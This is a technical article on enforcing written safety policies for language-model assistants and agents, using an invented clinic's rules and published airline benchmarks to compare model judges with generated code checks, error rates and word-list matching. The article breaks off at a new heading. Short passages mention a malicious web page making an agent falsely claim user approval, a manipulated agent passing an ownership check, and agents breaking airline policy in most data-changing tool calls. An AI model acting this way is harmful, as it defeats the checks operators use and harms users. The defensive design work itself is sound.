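# Turning written safety policies into code that checks language model outputs

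## Two ways to enforce a written policy

A guardrail is a component outside a language model that inspects the model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists the common kinds: lists of banned phrases, classifiers that learn to recognise harmful content, a second model that judges whether an output is acceptable, and monitors that inspect each action of a model that runs code or uses tools. The model that a guardrail inspects is called the target system. It may be a chatbot that only produces text or an agent, which is a language model that uses tools such as databases, web pages or program interfaces. An agent uses them through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function with named arguments.

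A policy here is a set of rules in ordinary language, and a rule is one requirement that an output or action can satisfy or break. In reinforcement learning, "policy" instead means the behaviour a model has learned. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) surveys the competing senses and defines a policy as requirements that a machine can enforce once someone has specified them. This definition excludes a law such as the European Union's data protection regulation until someone has broken it down into smaller rules.

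The easiest way to apply a policy is to paste it into the target system's own instructions. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because nothing prevents the model from ignoring the text. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this approach in a simulated airline booking service. The agent had the airline's policy in its instructions, but 66.3% of its tool calls that changed stored data broke the policy. The figure fell to 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the clause on when the agent must ask for confirmation. The agent ran on a 26-billion-parameter open model, so the rate can't be assumed to hold for the strongest models of 2026, but it shows why operators want to enforce policies with a component outside the model.

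Such a component can enforce a written policy in two ways. A model judge is a language model that reads the policy and the output and gives a verdict directly. A generated check is a program that a language model writes from a rule and that returns allow or deny. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposed generated checks for agents.

### A clinic's policy

Suppose a clinic runs a chat assistant. Patients ask it about treatments, and staff use it to look up records. The clinic (an invented one) has a short policy:

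- (A) Replies must not contain "cure", "guaranteed" or "risk-free".
- (B) Nursing staff may not be shown diagnosis records.
- (C) Replies must not raise false hope.

Rule A concerns the words in a reply, rule B depends on who is asking and what the assistant looks up, and rule C depends on the impression a reply leaves with a patient.

### Rule A with a model judge and with a program

OpenAI released a pair of open models for the judge's job in October 2025. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the model takes a policy and a piece of content together and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. The companion guide, OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), recommends a prompt with instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and safe content, and a few examples close to the boundary. A prompt for rule A on that pattern could look like this:

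```
INSTRUCTIONS
Decide whether the reply breaks rule A. Return JSON with the fields
"violation" (0 or 1), "rule_id" and "rationale" (one sentence).

DEFINITIONS
Forbidden words: "cure", "guaranteed", "risk-free", in capitals or
lower case.

VIOLATES (1)
The reply contains at least one forbidden word, whatever its meaning.

SAFE (0)
The reply contains no forbidden word.

EXAMPLES
"Success is guaranteed."                            1
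"There is no cure for asthma, but inhalers help."   1
"Most patients improve within six weeks."           0
"We keep your records on a secure server."          0
```

For the reply "The procedure is risk-free and takes ten minutes", the judge should return something like:

```
{"violation": 1, "rule_id": "A",
 "rationale": "The reply contains the forbidden word 'risk-free'."}
```

To get a generated check instead, the clinic gives rule A to a language model once and asks for a program. Five lines of Python are enough:

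```python
import re
FORBIDDEN = r"\b(cure|guaranteed|risk-free)\b"
def check_rule_a(reply):
    found = re.search(FORBIDDEN, reply, re.IGNORECASE)
    return "deny" if found else "allow"
```

The second line holds a search pattern with the three terms. `\b` marks the edge of a word, so "secure" does not count as "cure". The function searches the reply for the pattern, ignoring case, and returns "deny" if it finds a match. It returns "deny" for the reply about the risk-free procedure, as the judge should.

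The judge needs a model call for every reply, while the program needs none once the model has written the program. The judge also gives a reason, which the program does only if somebody adds a line that prints the matching word. Rule A doesn't specify whether "cured" counts as "cure". The program always lets "cured" through because of the `\b` after the final "e", and anyone who reads the second line can see that and change it. The prompt above doesn't specify it either, so the judge may flag "cured" in one reply and pass it in the next.

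Engineers who test AI systems face a similar choice in how to score a model's answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes scoring by code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer doesn't match the expected pattern. It describes scoring by a model as flexible and able to capture nuance, but more expensive, with results that can vary between runs.

### The chain behind a generated check

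Rule A is unusually simple because the program can take the reply just as it stands. A program for rule B needs to be told two things, the role of the person asking and the tables that the assistant wants to open:

```python
def check_rule_b(role, tables):
    blocked = role == "nursing" and "diagnosis" in tables
    return "deny" if blocked else "allow"
```

Extraction is the step that turns free text or logs into the named values a check takes as input, such as `role` and `tables`. A generated check's verdict therefore depends on the policy sentence, the program and the extracted facts. The table shows all four for the clinic's rules A and B and for an airline rule that Yu and colleagues translated.

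| Link | Rule A | Rule B | Airline rule from Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sentence | Replies must not contain three listed words | Nursing staff may not be shown diagnosis records | "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" |
| Program | Search the reply for the words | Compare the role with the tables | Block the flight-change tool while the cabin is basic economy |
| Extracted facts | The reply itself | Role: nursing; tables: medication, diagnosis | The cabin class of the reservation |
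| Verdict | Deny | Deny | Block |

An error at any step can make the verdict wrong. If the assistant is about to open both tables but extraction reports only the medication table, `check_rule_b` returns "allow" even though the program is correct. If extraction misses a table in 5 of every 100 forbidden requests, the program can allow those 5.

A model judge works out in a single step both what is true of the output and what the policy implies. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PL-Guard* that this makes its behaviour hard to inspect or debug. With a generated check, an engineer can print the extracted facts next to the program and find the fault.

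A code-based system may still use a language model at one or more steps. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the program before deployment, and at run time a model reads the agent's data and fills in the program's arguments. *VeriGuard* uses a model for the run-time step because an agent's data may be unstructured and a fixed extraction program would limit the system's flexibility.

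PL-Guard relies on a model even more heavily at the extraction link. In its design a model translates the policy once into logical rules over simple statements, such as "the user request is harmful". For each reply, a model then estimates how likely every statement is to be true. The system reads off the probability *q*<sub>T</sub> that the model's next word would be "True" and the probability *q*<sub>F</sub> that it would be "False", and computes

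*p* = *q*<sub>T</sub> / (*q*<sub>T</sub> + *q*<sub>F</sub>).

A logic program combines these values and recommends refusing or rewriting the reply if the probability of any rule for unsafe replies exceeds a threshold, set at 0.5 in the experiments. The steps from facts to verdict are written explicitly in code, but the facts are all model estimates.

In Yu and colleagues' system, a model translates the policy before deployment, and ordinary code does all the enforcement at run time. The code takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's statements. If a malicious web page gets the agent to claim that the user has approved a transfer, the claim has no effect on the check. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), likewise separates collecting facts from applying the policy. It records messages, tool calls and results as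 they occur, intercepts each action before it takes effect, builds the facts that the policy needs and passes them to a rule engine for the verdict.

The response to a "deny" is a separate design choice. Miculicich and colleagues tried four responses: ending the whole task, blocking the one action, halting the tool without returning a result to the agent, and telling the agent which policy it broke so it can make a new plan. Yu and colleagues return an error that names the rule and quotes the policy sentence behind it. For a chat reply that breaks rule A, the clinic could ask the target system for another draft.

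### Writing a check for each output, or once

Generated checks also differ in when the model writes them. A per-output check is a new program written for each output or action, as in GuardAgent. A write-once check is a program that the model writes before deployment and the guardrail runs on every output, as in the systems of Miculicich and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues. The in-car assistant in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) falls between the two. It translates its policy at the start of each conversation and matches the rules to the tools the car offers at that moment. One rule requires the assistant to close any window more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The translated rule specifies which tool reads the window positions, compares each position with 20 and produces a command to close every window above that figure.

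The timing affects how many model calls are needed. A per-output check, such as a model judge, needs at least one call for each output. For a write-once check, the number of calls depends on the number of programs, not the number of outputs. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) make this point in *Codifying the Judge* about the related task of choosing the better of two answers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 candidate programs, kept the more accurate ones, and could then compare thousands of pairs of answers without another model call.

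Timing also affects consistency, because a model may write different programs when it translates the same sentence twice. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which describes a tool for translating access rules into code, acknowledges that repeated runs on one written policy can yield different code. Yu and colleagues saw the same variation even with the model's sampling randomness set to zero, so they ran each translation five times and kept the rules that appeared in a majority of runs. With per-output checks, two nurses who make the same request could be subject to different programs that nobody has reviewed.

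Engineers can read, test and correct a write-once check before it is used with any patient or nurse, but any mistake they miss will recur until somebody notices it. Suppose the clinic's database stores some diagnoses in a table called `problem_list`. The program for rule B looks only for "diagnosis", so it will allow every nurse's request for `problem_list`. A model that writes a new program after seeing each request might recognise that the table holds diagnoses, but it might not.

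### Counting a guardrail's errors

A guardrail can go wrong in two directions. A miss is a violation that it lets through, and a false alarm is a compliant output that it flags. Many papers call a miss a false negative and a false alarm a false positive. Suppose the clinic's reviewers label 200 outputs by hand and find that 20 break the policy. The guardrail flags 24 outputs:

| | Breaks the policy | Complies | Total |
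|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail flags it | 18 | 6 (false alarms) | 24 |
| Guardrail passes it | 2 (misses) | 174 | 176 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real violations, here 18 of 24, or 75%. Recall is the share of real violations that the guardrail flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 192 of 200, or 96%. Accuracy can mislead when violations are rare, because a guardrail that passed all 200 outputs would still be 90% accurate without catching any violations.

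Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. A guardrail that blocks everything has 100% recall, but in this example its precision would be 10% and the assistant would be useless. Amer and colleagues call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output (no misses), permissive if it passes every permitted one (no false alarms), and exact if it does both.

The number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss depends on how much harm each would do. Chatterji and colleagues treat misses as more serious, since a miss may enable harm while a false alarm mainly makes the system less useful. The clinic would probably agree for rule B, because a nurse can ask a physician for a record the guardrail wrongly withheld, but nobody can take back a disclosure. All of these figures depend on the reviewers' labels. Two reviewers will seldom disagree about whether a reply contains "guaranteed", but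 they may well disagree about whether it raises false hope, in which case the precision and recall for rule C depend partly on who labelled the replies.

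## Which rules can be written as code

A rule can be written as code if the guardrail can observe every fact the rule depends on and someone can write down a procedure for computing a yes-or-no verdict from those facts. The procedure must always give the same verdict for the same facts.

In *Policy as Code*, Matveev (2026) arrived at much the same test while building an in-car assistant. Matveev wrote a rule as code if it was deterministic given grounded facts. For example, the rule that blocks the high beams while the fog lights are on went into the code of the tool that controls the lights. Rules that depend on interpreting the driver's request stayed in the model's instructions.

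### The clinic's three rules

Rule A, which bans the words "cure", "guaranteed" and "risk-free", can be written as code because checking it requires only the text of the reply. The clinic still has to decide whether "cured" counts, but after that every case is settled.

Rule B (no diagnosis records for nursing staff) can be written as code only if the guardrail receives the user's role. A login system can supply it, but if nurses and physicians share one login at the ward computer, `check_rule_b` has no reliable value for `role`.

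Rule C (no false hope) fails on both counts. "Most people with your diagnosis do well" may be fair comfort for one patient and false hope for another, so the guardrail would need the patient's prognosis. Even if the guardrail had the prognosis, nobody could write a procedure that separates encouragement from false hope in every possible wording.

The clinic could define a fact called `raises_false_hope` and have a model fill it in, as PL-Guard does. The program would then be one line long, but the model would make all the judgements when it extracted the fact. The definition of codability therefore includes only facts that a guardrail can read without judgement, such as a piece of text, a database field or the arguments of a tool call.

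Code can partly check many rules. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected 707 instructions for 50 agent applications and sorted their requirements by how they could be verified. Code can check some directly, and others need a model's judgement throughout. In between are requirements such as "The abstract should be no less than 100 words", where a model has to find the abstract before code can count its words. *VerIF* (2025) compared code with a model on a set of such requirements and found code more accurate for keywords, length and format, and the model more accurate for style and content. The model was QwQ-32B, an open model from early 2025.

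### A clear core and a disputed edge

Legal philosophers have long argued about how far a rule's wording determines how it applies. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) considered a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it.

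A program for the park rule could look like this:

```python
VEHICLES = {"car", "truck", "motorcycle"}
def check_park(item):
    return "deny" if item in VEHICLES else "allow"
```

The program decides every borderline case. It allows bicycles, roller skates and airplanes because they aren't on its list of banned vehicles. Whoever wrote the list decided those cases, perhaps without noticing. If a language model wrote the list, the model determined what gets blocked, and if the policy is vague, the list may block far too much.

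Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, objected that even the core meaning of a rule depends on its purpose. He gave the example of citizens who want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but a rule against vehicles in the park probably wasn't aimed at memorials. Fuller also imagined two men arrested under a law against sleeping in railway stations. One was a passenger who dozed off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but was arrested before he fell asleep. A program that tests whether a person is asleep in a station would flag the passenger but not the man with the blanket.

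*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) summarises Fuller's position as the claim that a rule's language alone can never determine a legal outcome. On that view, even rule A can't be fully written as code. "There is no cure for asthma" contains a forbidden word, but the clinic presumably wants honest sentences like this. An operator can accept some such cases if they are rare and a person can override the check, but the program will not find them because it checks only the wording.

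### Most agent benchmarks state no checkable rules

Before anyone can turn a rule into code, somebody has to write the rule down. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined how often that happens in benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare systems. They searched papers from January 2022 to March 2026, narrowed 553 candidates to 80 benchmarks for the security or safety of agents, and classified the policy that each one gives the agent:

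| Policy given to the agent | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 61% |
| Goals only, with key terms undefined | 19 | 24% |
| Checkable rules | 7 | 9% |
| Unclear | 5 | 6% |

A benchmark without a policy relies on the agent's common sense. In AgentHarm, for example, the agent should refuse to forge a passport even though it has no instruction to put safety before obedience. A typical goal-only policy prohibits the agent from fulfilling "anything unsafe" but doesn't define "unsafe".

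Five of the seven benchmarks with checkable rules have rules for the agent as a whole, and all five cover agents with a narrow job, such as handling airline bookings. The other two have rules for individual tasks. Hong and colleagues argue that it is feasible to list a narrow agent's rules in advance because its tasks and tools are limited. Even so, 20 of the 25 benchmarks for narrow agents have no such list.

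Hong and colleagues first hoped to reconstruct the missing policies from the benchmarks' expected answers, but the answers conflicted. In one task from a benchmark for sales software, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified "considering recent discussions". In another task, it is supposed to answer nearly the same question, so no single rule fits both expected answers.

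Benchmarks reflect what researchers choose to test, so companies may write more precise policies than these figures suggest. Even when a rule could be written as code, though, developers often seem to leave it to the model. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40 popular open-source agent systems. In 27 of them, it found a total of 268 requirements on the form of a model's reply that developers had stated only in the prompt, although code could always decide whether a reply met them. One trading system's prompt asks for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

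### How much of a policy code can enforce

Hong and colleagues then broke three policies down into individual requirements. The first is the airline policy from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents. The second comes from CAR-bench, the in-car benchmark for which Matveev built the assistant. The third covers the medical-records assistant from MedAgentBench, which had no safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one.

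The three policies contained 226 statements. The researchers set aside 100 as out of scope, mostly because they only give information ("User's profile contains their email"), concern the wider system, or don't fit the available tools. They counted each remaining requirement as enforceable if at least one of six kinds of check could enforce it.

| Policy | In-scope requirements | Enforceable by code | Share |
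|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

The six kinds of check are easiest to see in an airline agent:

| Kind of check | What it does | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Tests a tool call's arguments against stored data before the tool runs | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to the user |
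| Schema constraint | Rejects output that doesn't have a permitted form | Accept only a well-formed tool call or a message to the user |
| User confirmation | Has code, rather than the model, ask the user for approval | Show a fixed confirmation step before cancelling |
| Response template | Replaces the model's text with fixed text | Show a standard summary after a cancellation |
| Temporal logic | Restricts the order of tool calls | Block every other tool until the user has logged in |
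| Information flow | Tracks where data comes from and where it may go | Keep other passengers' data away from the agent |

The clinic's rule B would be an API validation. Rule A has no obvious place in the table, because most of these checks concern actions rather than the wording of a reply.

API validation alone covered 81% of the enforceable requirements in the airline policy, 65% in the in-car policy and 47% in the medical one. Together with schema constraints, user confirmation and response templates, it covered 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements (95%). The other five, all medical, needed temporal logic or information flow, which take more work to build. In tests by Hong and colleagues, adding the checks did not reduce agents' success at their tasks.

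The 74% figure has several caveats, some of which the researchers raise. Language models wrote the medical policy. GPT-5.2 produced 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools, and a largely automated hazard analysis added 38. Nobody with medical expertise reviewed them, so a hospital's real policy might look quite different. Without the medical policy, the share rises to 59 of 69 rules, or 86%, but those rules come from only two documents. The researchers also classified the rules by their own judgement. They consider 74% a lower bound because someone with a longer list of checks might be able to enforce more rules.

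The 74% figure may not be a lower bound for policies in general. The airline and in-car policies qualified for the study because they already contained checkable rules, and the prompt for GPT-5.2 asked for verifiable ones. A policy made up of goals such as "do nothing unsafe" would probably have a much lower share of enforceable rules. Some rules classed as enforceable also lack details needed to write a check. The researchers left out ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements when they built the checks, because writing those ten takes medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

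The checks also needed facts that the original tools did not collect. The airline tool for cancelling a ticket took only the ticket's number, so a check could not compare the ticket's owner with the user. Hong and colleagues added a user ID to the tool's arguments, and made similar additions to 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical ones. The agent fills in these arguments, so a confused or manipulated agent could supply the owner's ID and pass the check unless something else ties the ID to the logged-in user. Yu and colleagues' system prevents this by never taking facts from the agent's statements.

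One of the researchers built the checks, so the study shows what a program can enforce, but not whether a language model would write the program correctly. Hong and colleagues classify GuardAgent as a method that can't guarantee anything, because a model writes its code.

### A codable sentence can have two readings

The airline policy forbids changing basic economy flights but lets any customer change cabin, so it is unclear whether a customer may upgrade to economy and then change the flight. A check that reads the current cabin class, like the airline check in the first section, would allow this, while one that reads the cabin class at booking would refuse it. Both checks are simple functions of stored data, and the policy gives no reason to prefer either.

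*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines the airline policy clause by clause and lists 15 points where the text gives no rule, contradicts itself or has more than one defensible reading. The designers of a later version of the benchmark had to decide whether to allow the upgrade manoeuvre in two test tasks. They allowed it in one and refused it in the other, and did not change the policy.

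A retail policy from the same benchmark had only two such points, and neither affected any result. Each retail action depends on one status field, such as "pending" or "delivered", and the tools already reject an action when the status is wrong. Cao suggests that simple policies are easier to build into tools, but notes that two policies are too few to separate the effect of simple wording from that of strict tools.

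### Four kinds of requirement that resisted code

Thirty-three in-scope requirements in the three policies resisted all six kinds of check. Hong and colleagues found four recurring themes among them.

A rule about tone, such as one requiring a medical assistant to stay neutral, has the same problem as rule C. The guardrail has the full text, but nobody can state a procedure for recognising neutrality.

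**No fabrication.** The airline agent may only pass on information that came from the user or from its tools. A guardrail can store everything the tools returned, but recognizing that "your flight leaves just after lunch" matches a departure time of 13:10 requires understanding language. Code can do more when an invented value ends up in a tool call. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) translates the airline policy into logical formulas, one of which requires a refund amount to derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the check rejects an amount the agent made up.

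**Following a procedure.** The airline agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip. Both steps are questions in a conversation and need not leave any trace in the record of tool calls. Code can enforce an order when the steps are tool calls, as in He and colleagues' rule for cancellations. In simplified notation:

∀*c* ∈ Cancel ∃*n* ∈ NotFlown: *n* ≺ *c* and *n*.reservation = *c*.reservation and *n*.result = true

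Every cancellation *c* must come after a call *n* that looked up the same reservation and confirmed that the customer has not yet flown any part of it. Hong and colleagues suggest enforcing the order of questions by splitting the agent in two, so that the part that asks about the trip starts only when the customer's details are complete. That would be stricter than the original rule and would mean rebuilding the agent.

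Some rules look precise but contain a term that takes common sense to interpret. Hong and colleagues give the example of the airline's rule that the agent must not offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks" for it.

### Rewriting a vague rule as a narrower one

Most of the airline's compensation policy is codable. A customer qualifies with silver or gold membership, travel insurance or a business-class ticket. The certificate is worth $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. A check for these conditions is short:

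```python
def check_certificate(member, insured, cabin, status, passengers, amount):
    eligible = member in ("silver", "gold") or insured or cabin == "business"
    rate = {"cancelled": 100, "delayed": 50}.get(status)
    correct = rate is not None and amount == rate * passengers
    return "allow" if eligible and correct else "deny"
```

For three gold members on a cancelled flight, the check allows a certificate for $300 and no other amount. It leaves out the condition for delayed flights, where the policy permits the certificate after "changing or cancelling the reservation". Whoever writes the check has to choose one reading of this clause. The models that Cao tested treated it as requiring the customer to change or cancel first, while the benchmark's expected answers are more lenient. On the two tasks that depend on the clause, the models matched the expected answer in 1 of 24 runs.

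The request itself is harder. No database field records whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation. Hong and colleagues suggest a narrower rule that code can enforce: block the compensation tools until the user's response exactly matches the word "compensation". Ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces, that becomes:

```python
def check_request(messages):
    asked = any(m.strip().lower() == "compensation" for m in messages)
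    return "allow" if asked else "deny"
```

Taken literally, the customer's whole message has to be that one word. A looser version would accept the word anywhere in a message. The table compares the two on some invented messages:

| Customer's message | Explicit request? | Whole message must match | Word may appear anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compensation" | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| "I'd like compensation for the cancelled flight." | Yes | Deny | Allow |
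| "Can I have a voucher for the trouble?" | Yes | Deny | Deny |
| "Quiero una compensación." | Yes | Deny | Deny |
| "Am I entitled to compensation?" | Debatable | Deny | Allow |
| "I don't want compensation, just a new flight." | No | Deny | Allow |

The exact match guarantees that the tool can't issue a certificate until the customer has sent the word, even if somebody has manipulated the agent, and anyone can confirm this by reading the program. However, it refuses three of the four clear requests in the table. The looser version refuses two of them and also allows a certificate for a customer who has just declined compensation. Hong and colleagues offer the rewrite as an illustration and did not test it, so the number of real requests it would refuse is unknown.

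The airline could soften the refusals by having the blocked tool return an error that tells the agent to ask the customer to type "compensation". The customer who wanted a voucher would then get one after an extra step. But an agent that raised the subject unprompted could pass the check the same way, once the customer typed the word. The check also only prevents the agent from *issuing* compensation, while the original rule forbids *offering* it, so an agent can break the rule in conversation without calling any tool.

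Other designers don't allow this kind of rewriting. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns users' corrections of a coding agent into lasting rules, requires a check to preserve the original rule's meaning, scope and exceptions. A separate model call tests each proposed check against examples. A rule that needs interpretation goes to a model judge. If no reliable check emerges, the system keeps a clear rule as guidance for the agent and sets an ambiguous one aside. The in-car system in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* also keeps a rule only as advice if it can't match the rule's required action to valid arguments of a real tool.

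Hong and colleagues treat the choice as an engineering trade-off between the cost of building a check and the risk that remains. The exact match makes sense for an airline that loses more from improper payouts than from annoyed customers. Since the rewrite changes what customers can get, whoever is responsible for the policy should make the decision. A language model shouldn't make it silently while translating the policy into code.

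The clinic may have made such a trade already. Rule A reads like a narrow rewrite of rule C, since "cure", "guaranteed" and "risk-free" often raise false hope. But a sentence like "You'll be back to your old self in no time" can also raise false hope without using any of those words.

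## Forbidden words and what matching them achieves

Rule A needs only a search for three terms, but the program still has to settle what counts as containing a term. The crudest version is a substring search, which looks for the letters of each term anywhere in the reply:

```python
TERMS = ["cure", "guaranteed", "risk-free"]
def check_rule_a(reply):
    return "deny" if any(t in reply for t in TERMS) else "allow"
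```

The table improves this version one change at a time. Each row shows a reply that the program got wrong before the change.

| Change | Reply that the program got wrong before | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Match whole words only | "Log in through our secure patient portal." | False alarm, because "secure" contains "cure" |
| Ignore letter case | "Guaranteed relief in two weeks." | Miss |
| Normalise characters | "The scan is risk-free", typed with a non-breaking hyphen | Miss |
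| Add inflected forms | "This cream cures eczema." | Miss |
| Allow a space in the phrase | "The scan is risk free." | Miss |

The whole-word change uses the marker `\b` from the first section. The substring search caught "cures" because the word contains "cure", but the whole-word search misses it until someone adds "cures" as well.

Text that looks the same on screen can consist of different characters, and normalisation converts these variants to a common form. For example, word processors have a non-breaking hyphen that keeps "risk-free" on one line, but it doesn't match the hyphen on the keyboard. The "é" in the French *guéri* ("cured") can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines several normalisation procedures. One of them, NFKC, merges the two versions of "é". But it turns the non-breaking hyphen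 into a typographic hyphen, which still differs from the keyboard one, so the program has to replace that character itself.

With all five changes, the check looks like this:

```python
import re, unicodedata
FORBIDDEN = r"\b(cure[sd]?|curing|guarantee(s|d|ing)?|risk[\s-]+free)\b"
def check_rule_a(reply):
    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", reply)
    text = text.replace("\u2010", "-").replace("_", " ")
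    found = re.search(FORBIDDEN, text, re.IGNORECASE)
    return "deny" if found else "allow"
```

The code also replaces underscores with spaces. Many chat assistants format their replies in Markdown, where `_guaranteed_` appears in italics. In Python's regular expressions, an underscore is part of a word, so without this step `\bguaranteed\b` wouldn't match the italic version.

The inflected forms go beyond the policy's wording and cause new false alarms. The check now blocks "Avoid cured meats before the test" and "We guarantee your privacy".

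### The forbidden-words check in IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used benchmark with a check much like the clinic's. Its 541 prompts use 25 kinds of instruction that a program can verify, such as a minimum length or a list of words to leave out.

In Google Research's *Tests for instructions.py*, the forbidden-words check ignores letter case, so a text containing "power" breaks a ban on "POWER". It matches only whole words, so "Generative" and "Transformer" are allowed under a ban on "GENE" and "TRANSFORM". *MaXIFE* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, also counts inflected forms, so "cats" breaks a ban on "cat". An instruction not to use a word can be read either way, so the same reply could pass on one benchmark and fail on the other.

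Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that code can completely verify very few instructions. For example, a model told to end an email with a particular sentence might put that sentence in bold, and the formatting marks would make an exact comparison fail. They therefore added a "loose" score, which accepts a reply if any of eight versions of it passes. The versions cover every combination of keeping or removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line.

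The safe way to enforce a ban on a word is to flag a reply if any version of it contains the word. A guardrail should not pass a reply just because one version passes. If "guaranteed" appears only in the first line, the version without that line passes. Zhou and colleagues warn of the same effect for word counts.

Models now follow most of these instructions without any guardrail. In November 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 79.3% of the prompts on the loose score. Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicIFEval*, measured 95.0% for GPT-5 and 96.3% for Gemini 3 Flash on 321 English prompts adapted from the benchmark. They also found that models are much better at leaving out a named word than at including one. If the clinic put rule A in its assistant's instructions, the assistant would probably break it rarely, and the program would check for the remaining violations. These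 scores may overstate the models' ability, though. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that most models overfit to the small set of constraints in existing benchmarks.

### Languages written without spaces

The marker `\b` works for English because spaces and punctuation separate its words. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) lists seven scripts that don't separate words with spaces: Han (Chinese characters), the Japanese scripts hiragana and katakana, Thai, Myanmar, Khmer and Lao.

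Suppose the clinic adds 治愈, Chinese for "cure", to its list. The whole-word search misses it in 这种疗法可以治愈哮喘 ("this therapy can cure asthma") because the word has other characters directly on both sides, so the search finds no boundary.

Without the boundaries, the search finds 治愈 ("cure") but also produces false matches, as it did with "secure". It would flag 疾病防治愈发重要 ("preventing and treating disease is increasingly important") because the last character of 防治 ("prevent and treat") and the first of 愈发 ("increasingly") together form 治愈.

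The same thing happens in Khmer. *THA* (2026) describes a program that converts Khmer number words to digits and back. When its developers turned off the boundary filter, the program matched "ten" inside the word for "to cover" and changed the end of the word to "10". It split 9 of 62,175 dictionary entries this way. The rate is low, but most of the entries were single words, so the test would rarely reveal a match that straddles two words, like the one in the Chinese example.

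A more reliable method is to divide the text into words before searching it. Unicode has default rules for this, which *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) tried as a replacement for splitting at spaces. But in Chinese these rules separate nearly every character, so the word 治愈 gives the same result as 治 and 愈 that happen to be side by side. The clinic would need a program that divides Chinese text using a dictionary or a trained model, and any mistake it made could cause a miss or a false alarm.

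Other steps also change with the language. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) extended IFEval to French, Spanish and Japanese. It dropped the letter-case instructions for Japanese, which has no capitals, and native speakers wrote checking functions for the features of each language. A clinic that serves patients in four languages therefore needs more than a translated list of forbidden words.

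### Containing the word and making the claim

The clinic presumably adopted rule A to stop its assistant from promising patients a cure. A reply can contain a listed word without making such a promise, or make the promise without the word:

| Reply | Listed term? | Promises a cure? |
|---|---|---|
| "This treatment will cure your asthma." | Yes | Yes |
| "No treatment can cure asthma." | Yes | No |
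| "You asked if the cream is 'guaranteed' to work. It isn't." | Yes | No |
| "Your asthma will be gone for good by spring." | No | Yes |

The second reply negates the claim, and the third quotes a word from the patient's question to correct it. Philosophers and linguists call the difference between using a word and talking about it the use–mention distinction. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) examines this distinction in online moderation, where people often quote a hateful phrase to object to it. Earlier research had identified such quotations as a typical source of false alarms in detecting toxic comments.

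The clinic could add an exception for sentences with "no" before the listed word. This would let "No treatment can cure asthma" through, but also "No other clinic can cure you this fast". Paraphrases are even harder to handle, because there are endless ways to promise a recovery. People who know a list exists can also reword a text to avoid it.

Some invented figures show what this does to the error rates. Suppose the assistant sends 1,000 replies, of which 40 promise a cure. The list flags 50 replies, and 30 of those are real promises:

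| | Promises a cure | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List flags it | 30 | 20 (false alarms) | 50 |
| List passes it | 10 (misses) | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is 30 of 50, or 60%, and recall is 30 of 40, or 75%.

The clinic can raise recall by adding common paraphrases to the list. If the additions catch 5 of the 10 missed promises but also flag 25 more harmless replies, recall rises to 88% (35 of 40 promises) and precision falls to 44% (35 of 80 flagged replies).

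These figures measure how well the word list detects promises. If we instead apply the text of rule A, all of the original 50 flagged replies are violations and precision is 100%. That is the right measure if the words themselves are the problem, for instance because an advertising code bans "risk-free" in any context. If the clinic cares about promises, a program that follows rule A perfectly can still miss a quarter of them.

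### A blocklist applied to the web

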